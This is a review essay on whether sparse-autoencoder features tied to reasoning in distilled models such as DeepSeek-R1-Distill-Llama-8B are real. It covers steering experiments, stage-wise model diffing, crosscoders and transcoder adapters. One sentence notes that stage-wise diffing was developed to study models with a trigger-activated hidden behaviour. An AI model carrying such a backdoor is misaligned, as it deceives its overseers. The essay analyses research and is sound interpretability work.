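A developer with the username caiovicentino1 came closer to testing AIRI's method in the 2026 model card *Qwen3.5-4B TopK SAE · Layer 18*. The developer used ReasonScore to rank the features of a new SAE for Qwen3.5-4B, then amplified the top five together on 50 grade-school word problems from GSM8K. Accuracy fell from 88% to 80%. The developer concluded that ReasonScore finds the rhetoric of reasoning and not the computation. A separate search for features that were more active in correct answers than in wrong ones found an almost entirely different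 set.

An eight-point loss on 50 questions is a difference of four questions, so it is no more significant than AIRI's gain on AIME. The developer also warns about the sample size, citing another intervention in the same series that was 13 points ahead after 15 questions but level after 50. The baseline got only six questions wrong, so accuracy had more room to fall than to rise.

The method also differed from AIRI's. The developer trained the SAE on educational web pages, without reasoning traces, and computed ReasonScore by comparing reasoning text with web text. The developer amplified features by tripling their current strength, which has no effect where a feature is inactive and is a much weaker intervention than AIRI's. When the developer tripled only the top-ranked feature, the output for three test prompts stayed exactly the same.

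Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Reasoning Behaviors and Where to Find Them*, studied DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a closer relative of the model AIRI studied. They trained an SAE on one activation per reasoning step, found the features most active in steps that GPT-5 had classified as reflection, and averaged them into a single direction. They then scaled the activation's component along this direction up or down. On AIME 2025, the average number of reflection steps was 90.5 without steering, 58.6 at the strongest suppression and 166.9 at the strongest amplification.

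One example from Galichin et al. is the polar-coordinates problem that gave AIRI's paper its title. The model reflected twice under suppression, four times without steering and six times under amplification, and its answer was correct each time.

Zhang and colleagues also looked for directions that make the model more certain of its next token. Steering with these directions reduced reflection steps on AIME 2025 from 90.5 to 33.8, and steps that switch approaches from 35.5 to 5.9. Accuracy fell from 23.3% to 20.0%, a difference of one problem out of 30, which they call statistically insignificant. By that standard, four of the seven AIME gains in AIRI's table are also insignificant. When Zhang and colleagues instead fitted a mixture of three such directions to each question, accuracy rose by up to 4.66 points, with 13.69% fewer tokens.

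That last figure is a best case, and the method is more flexible than fixed steering because it fits the mixture to each question. Still, with nearly two thirds of the reflection removed, the model solved at most one fewer problem. Much of what a small distilled model writes after "wait" may be checking that changes nothing, so amplifying it would mostly make the output longer. Feature #61104 produced shorter traces and higher scores, which fits this explanation better than it fits the claim in AIRI's abstract.

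### What a steering effect proves

If steering with a feature's direction reliably changes the output, and random directions of the same size don't, then the later layers respond to that direction. This is causal evidence, which reading activating examples can't provide. But apart from the scale factor $f_i^{\max}$, the steering formula uses only the SAE's decoder, and whether a feature is active depends on the encoder. Steering therefore shows the effect of adding a direction to the model's activations, but doesn't show what normally causes that direction to appear there.

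A feature that detects only hedging words could therefore produce every result in AIRI's table. If such a feature is active on "maybe" in any context and its direction makes "wait" more likely, amplifying it adds more "wait" to the trace. The model learned from R1's text that rechecking tends to follow "wait", so it rechecks its work, which uses more tokens and sometimes catches a mistake. The model would be reasoning more, but the feature would represent only a habit of speech. Ma and colleagues make this argument, and AIRI's selection method is open to it because one criterion for accepting a feature was its effect on the next word.

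Fang and colleagues measured how much the word can do alone, on the same 8B model. They collected problems that the model had answered wrongly, added "wait" to the end of its reasoning and let it continue. This corrected 21% of the wrong answers on MATH-500, 6% on GPQA and 1% on AIME 2025. When they also steered the continuation with a feature for a suitable strategy, the rates were 33%, 12% and 6%. So on MATH-500 one inserted word achieved almost two thirds of what the word and the feature achieved together, though the feature did add something. (These rates can't be compared with AIRI's gains, because Fang and colleagues started from wrong answers only and steering had nothing to break.)

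Galichin et al. also compared steering with directly raising the scores of words typical of a strategy. Three language models judged whether the next 512 tokens showed the strategy more clearly than an unsteered continuation did. On the 8B model, averaged over five strategies, steering succeeded 72% of the time on AIME problems and 85% on GPQA, compared with 32% and 44% for raising word scores. In one example, raising the score of "another" led the model to write "let me check m=another value" and continue as before, while steering made it try a different approach.

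Fang and colleagues infer that their features encode deeper concepts than keywords. Their comparison does show that a feature can do more than a short list of words. However, they steered at the last layer, where adding a fixed direction raises and lowers the scores of the whole vocabulary in a nearly fixed pattern. If that is enough to change the model's strategy, then a well-chosen bias towards certain words can redirect reasoning, and the feature need not represent the strategy.

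AIRI's features act earlier, at layer 19, so they have more scope to influence something other than the next word. Researchers could test whether they do by steering the model while blocking the ten words in the reasoning vocabulary. They could also raise the probability of those words directly, until the words appear as often as they do under steering, and then compare accuracy. The AAAI paper reports neither test.

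Higher accuracy doesn't validate the SAE dictionary either. In *Feature Extraction and Steering for Enhanced Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Li, Wang and colleagues improved reasoning by steering with SAE features, but also with directions computed without an SAE.

Steering is more informative as a test of what a feature's label predicts. Galichin and colleagues label #4395 and #46691 as reflection, and amplifying either one lengthened the traces on all three benchmarks, as the label would suggest. They label #61104 as uncertainty, which should also mean more hesitation and longer traces, but amplifying it shortened the traces every time. The feature may represent a willingness to settle for a provisional answer, or a constant push at twice the normal maximum may have an effect that the feature never has in ordinary use.

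## Whether the features exist before reasoning training

Galichin and colleagues conclude that training Llama-3.1-8B on R1's text created most of the features. Three later studies of the same two models complicate that conclusion.

### Stage-wise diffing

Galichin's team used stage-wise diffing, which retrains an SAE step by step on different models and data to see when a feature appears. They first trained an SAE on Llama's activations over SlimPajama, a large collection of mostly web text that resembles Llama's original training data. They then continued training it along two routes. One switched the text to R1's reasoning traces and then the model to the reasoning model, and the other made the same switches in reverse order. Each step used 30% of the tokens needed to train an SAE from scratch.

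These steps train only the SAE and leave both language models fixed. The paper's statement that exposure to reasoning data alone is "insufficient to develop these features" therefore means that the SAE's dictionary did not acquire them.

At each stage, the researchers compared the direction $u$ of each original feature with every direction $v$ in the new dictionary, using cosine similarity:

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert\,\lVert v \rVert}$$

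Two directions that point the same way score 1, and two at right angles score 0. A feature counted as present if at least one direction in the new dictionary scored 0.7 or more, which corresponds to an angle of about 46 degrees or less. The results were:

| Stage | Model | Text | 46 verified features | All 200 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Llama | Web | 0% | 6% |
| Model changed | Reasoning model | Web | 0% | 9% |
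| Data changed | Llama | Reasoning | 4% | 17% |
| Data, then model | Reasoning model | Reasoning | 60% | 78% |
| Model, then data | Reasoning model | Reasoning | 51% | 73% |

(The figure of 51% can't be exact for 46 features, because 23 of them would be 50% and 24 would be 52%.)

According to the abstract, the features are present "only in models with reasoning capabilities". According to the body of the paper, "most" of them emerge only after reasoning training, which fits the table better. With reasoning text, the SAE found about two of the verified features and 34 of the 200 candidates in Llama.

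### What a missing dictionary entry means

An SAE learns directions that are active on its training text, so a model can have a direction that its SAE's dictionary lacks. AIRI's original SAE found all 46 directions in the reasoning model, but an SAE retrained on that model's activations over web text contained none of them, as the second row of the table shows. The 0% for Llama on web text is therefore weak evidence that Llama lacks these directions.

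The 4% is harder to dismiss because that SAE was trained on Llama's activations on reasoning traces. The fairest comparison is with the last row, where the SAE also had one round of training on reasoning traces but used the reasoning model's activations. There, the method detected 51% of the features. If Llama had all 46 features and the method detected them equally well in both models, it should have detected more than 20 in Llama, but it detected about two. The models clearly differ at layer 19 when they read the same text.

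That difference could reflect new features or a change in the angle of old ones. Galichin and colleagues acknowledge that their threshold may miss a feature if fine-tuning rotated it. The test can also miss a feature that is spread over several dictionary entries. If a direction in the reasoning model is an equal mixture of three perpendicular directions in Llama's dictionary, its cosine similarity with each is $1/\sqrt{3}$, or about 0.58, so the test classifies it as absent even though Llama's dictionary can reconstruct it exactly.

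The threshold comes from *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, in which Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic developed the method to study models with a hidden behaviour that a trigger sets off. They followed each feature by its position in the dictionary, which stays the same during retraining, and took a similarity below 0.7 to mean that the feature had rotated. They also warned that a model's whole representation could drift during fine-tuning without any important change in how the model works. AIRI's 46 features came from a separately trained SAE and had no position to follow, so AIRI took a low similarity as evidence that a feature was absent rather than rotated.

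Separately trained SAEs often find different features in the same model. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. In one case, SAEs with 131,000 features trained on part of Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of them. SAEs of the type AIRI used were more stable, but Paulo and Belrose still advise against treating any SAE's features as a complete list of those a model uses.

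This is relevant to the 40% to 49% of verified features that are missing even at the final stage, where the model is known to have them. Galichin's team attribute the misses mainly to retraining an SAE instead of training one from scratch. They acknowledge that the method can produce both false negatives and false positives, but believe their main finding still holds. Training a second SAE from scratch on the original model and data would show how many of the 46 features the matching test can find under ideal conditions.

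The experiment also lacks a comparison with features unrelated to reasoning. The 154 candidates that the researchers could not classify show the same jump as the verified features. Subtracting the verified features from the 200 shows that about 21% of these candidates were present in Llama on reasoning text, and about 80% at the end of either route. Features for the layout of R1's traces or for mathematical notation might show the jump too, because only the final stage combines the model and the kind of text that produced the original dictionary. The jump is therefore weak support for the paper's claim that ReasonScore picks out reasoning rather than general capabilities.

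The zeros on web text are slight evidence in the features' favour. Web text contains plenty of "maybe" and "however", so a feature that responded to such words everywhere should have had a good chance of turning up there. But if a feature mainly tracks "wait" as R1 uses it, as the critique by Ma and colleagues would suggest, training may have produced only a way of talking.

### A backtracking direction in Llama

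Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, looked for a direction in Llama without using an SAE. They had the reasoning model answer 300 prompts and used GPT-4o to mark the sentences where it backtracked. They then ran Llama over the same traces and recorded its activations at layer 10, roughly 8 to 13 tokens before each backtracking sentence. This window usually covers the start of the previous sentence, before any "wait" has appeared. The direction is the average activation in these windows minus the average over all the sampled positions:

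$$v = \bar{x}_{\text{before backtracking}} - \bar{x}_{\text{all}}$$

Ward and colleagues repeated the calculation with the reasoning model's own activations and got a direction with a cosine similarity of about 0.74 to Llama's. Adding either direction to the reasoning model made it write "wait" and "hmm" much more often, with about equal effect. Neither direction had this effect on Llama. They conclude that Llama already had the representation and that reasoning training repurposed it.

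They checked whether the direction simply promotes "wait" by calculating its direct effect on the next-token scores. The layer-10 direction from Llama did not noticeably raise the scores of "wait" or "but". This rules out a direct push towards "wait", though later layers could still turn the direction into one. Directions taken from later layers did raise those scores, but were less effective for steering. Random noise, the average activation, and directions for other kinds of reasoning step all had smaller effects than the layer-10 direction, although noise alone produced some extra "wait"s.

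The outcome measure has the familiar weakness of counting cue words, which can appear without backtracking. GPT-4o classified 63% of the sentences containing the keyword as backtracking without steering, and 48% at the two highest steering strengths in that check. The researchers' own reading classified about 83% of keyword sentences as real backtracking. Some of the "wait"s induced by steering probably don't mark real backtracking.

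It is unclear what the direction represents. It is active across much of the text, even where no backtracking follows, and some backtracking happens without it. In an online summary, Ward, Lin and colleagues say they tested whether it stood for something like uncertainty and got inconclusive results. Another candidate is confidence. *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that a direction derived from models' stated confidence changes how likely they are to backtrack after proposing an answer. A direction derived from backtracking did not transfer to confidence in the same way, so the two are related but not interchangeable.

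### Features that raise or lower the chance of "wait"

Troitskii and colleagues compared the two models with a crosscoder, a variant of the SAE that learns one dictionary for both models. Each feature in the dictionary has a separate direction for each model. If the direction is much longer for one model than for the other, the feature belongs mainly to that model, and if the lengths are similar, the models share it.

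Their crosscoder had 32,768 features at layer 15. They estimated how much each feature changed the reasoning model's probability of writing "wait" next, then examined the 50 that raised it most and the 50 that lowered it most. Both groups contained many features shared by the two models and some exclusive to the reasoning model. The group that lowered the probability had more of these exclusive features. None of the 50 that raised it belonged to Llama alone.

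The model uses both features that existed before reasoning training and new ones. The researchers advise taking this classification "with a grain of salt", because earlier work had shown that crosscoders sort features imperfectly.

Their steering results also show why a feature's link to "wait" is weak evidence of its value for reasoning. Amplifying many of the features that raised the probability of "wait" soon produced strings of repeated "wait"s. Some of the features that lowered it led to more varied behaviour, such as starting again from an earlier step or expressing uncertainty. In a test on 100 MATH-500 problems, steering any of four features during the first 100 tokens lengthened the typical response by 21% to 45%. Accuracy stayed within three percentage points of the 81% baseline for three of them. It fell to 61% for the fourth, which added the most length and was the only one of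 the four that raised the probability of "wait".

### Steering Llama into reasoning

If Llama already has the parts of reasoning, steering might trigger them. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026) tested this on nine pairs of base and reasoning models in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*. For each pair, they sorted the reasoning model's sentences into 5 to 15 kinds of step, such as checking a result, and trained a steering direction in the base model for each kind.

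They then built a hybrid in which the base model writes the text. Wherever the two models disagree about the next token, the reasoning model's activations determine which kind of step is due, and the hybrid adds the matching direction to the base model. The score is the share of the accuracy gap that the hybrid closes:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{hybrid} - \text{base}}{\text{reasoning model} - \text{base}}$$

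Average recovery was about 76% for the four models trained purely by reinforcement learning, about 11% for the four distilled models, and roughly zero for AIRI's model. On MATH-500, Llama scored 32.3%, the hybrid 33.1% and the reasoning model 94.0%. The hybrid did slightly worse than Llama alone on two other math problem sets.

The title of Venhoff and colleagues' paper dates from October 2025, when the first version drew a more general conclusion about base models. The 2026 version limits that conclusion to reinforcement learning, which mostly teaches a model when to use abilities it already has. According to Venhoff and colleagues, distillation installs new mechanisms or substantially changes old ones. Galichin's team studied a distilled model, so the revised conclusion supports them.

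The strength of that support is less certain. Recovery among the distilled models rose with size, to around 20% at 14 and 32 billion parameters, so the result for Llama partly reflects a small base model. All four models trained by reinforcement learning started from Qwen models, so there is no comparable Llama to check against. The researchers also say that their method of finding directions may work less well for distilled models. And a failure to make Llama reason doesn't show that it lacks the relevant representations, since Ward's direction exists in Llama but has no visible effect there.

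### Old inputs and new outputs

These findings conflict with the claim that Llama has nothing resembling the reasoning features, but they are compatible with the weaker claim that most of the 46 features are new at layer 19. Ward's team studied layer 10, several tokens before the model backtracks. AIRI studied layer 19, around the cue words, and selected features partly for their effect on the next word. Llama could already have the earlier signal, and reasoning training could add the later directions that use it to produce the word "wait".

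Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, found this arrangement in a related pair of models, Qwen2.5-Math-7B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. They kept the base model's feed-forward blocks, which process each token separately within a layer, and trained a sparse add-on to supply whatever reasoning training had changed in them, so each feature of the add-on represents new computation. A language model classified only 8.6% of a sample of these features as specific to reasoning, and far more as related to technical subjects or ordinary language.

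In one example, the model had correctly worked out that the answer was 70, but its most likely next word was "Wait". Hu and colleagues found that the largest contributions to this prediction came from new features that promote hesitation words. These features drew mainly on representations the base model already had, along with new features active on the prompt's formatting. The proposed answer contributed nothing meaningful, and no new feature appeared to check it or express doubt.

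They then removed all 5,623 features of these two types from the add-on. Responses became less than half as long, and accuracy held on three of four benchmarks but fell from 26% to 20% on the fourth, AIME 2025. Adding the same features to a version of the model that almost never hesitated raised its use of "wait" to 8.2 per 1,000 tokens. In this pair of models, then, much of the new mechanism for hesitation produces words that express doubt, and there is no sign of a new mechanism for the doubting itself. However, the add-on covers only the feed-forward blocks, so part of such a mechanism could lie in changes to attention, which moves information between tokens.

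AIRI's 46 features may or may not work the same way. A direct test would run Llama over the reasoning traces and measure its layer-19 activations along each of the 46 directions, without a new dictionary or a matching threshold. If the activations rose and fell in the same places as in the reasoning model, Llama would already have the signals, though the test would not show how it uses them. Galichin and colleagues do not report this measurement.
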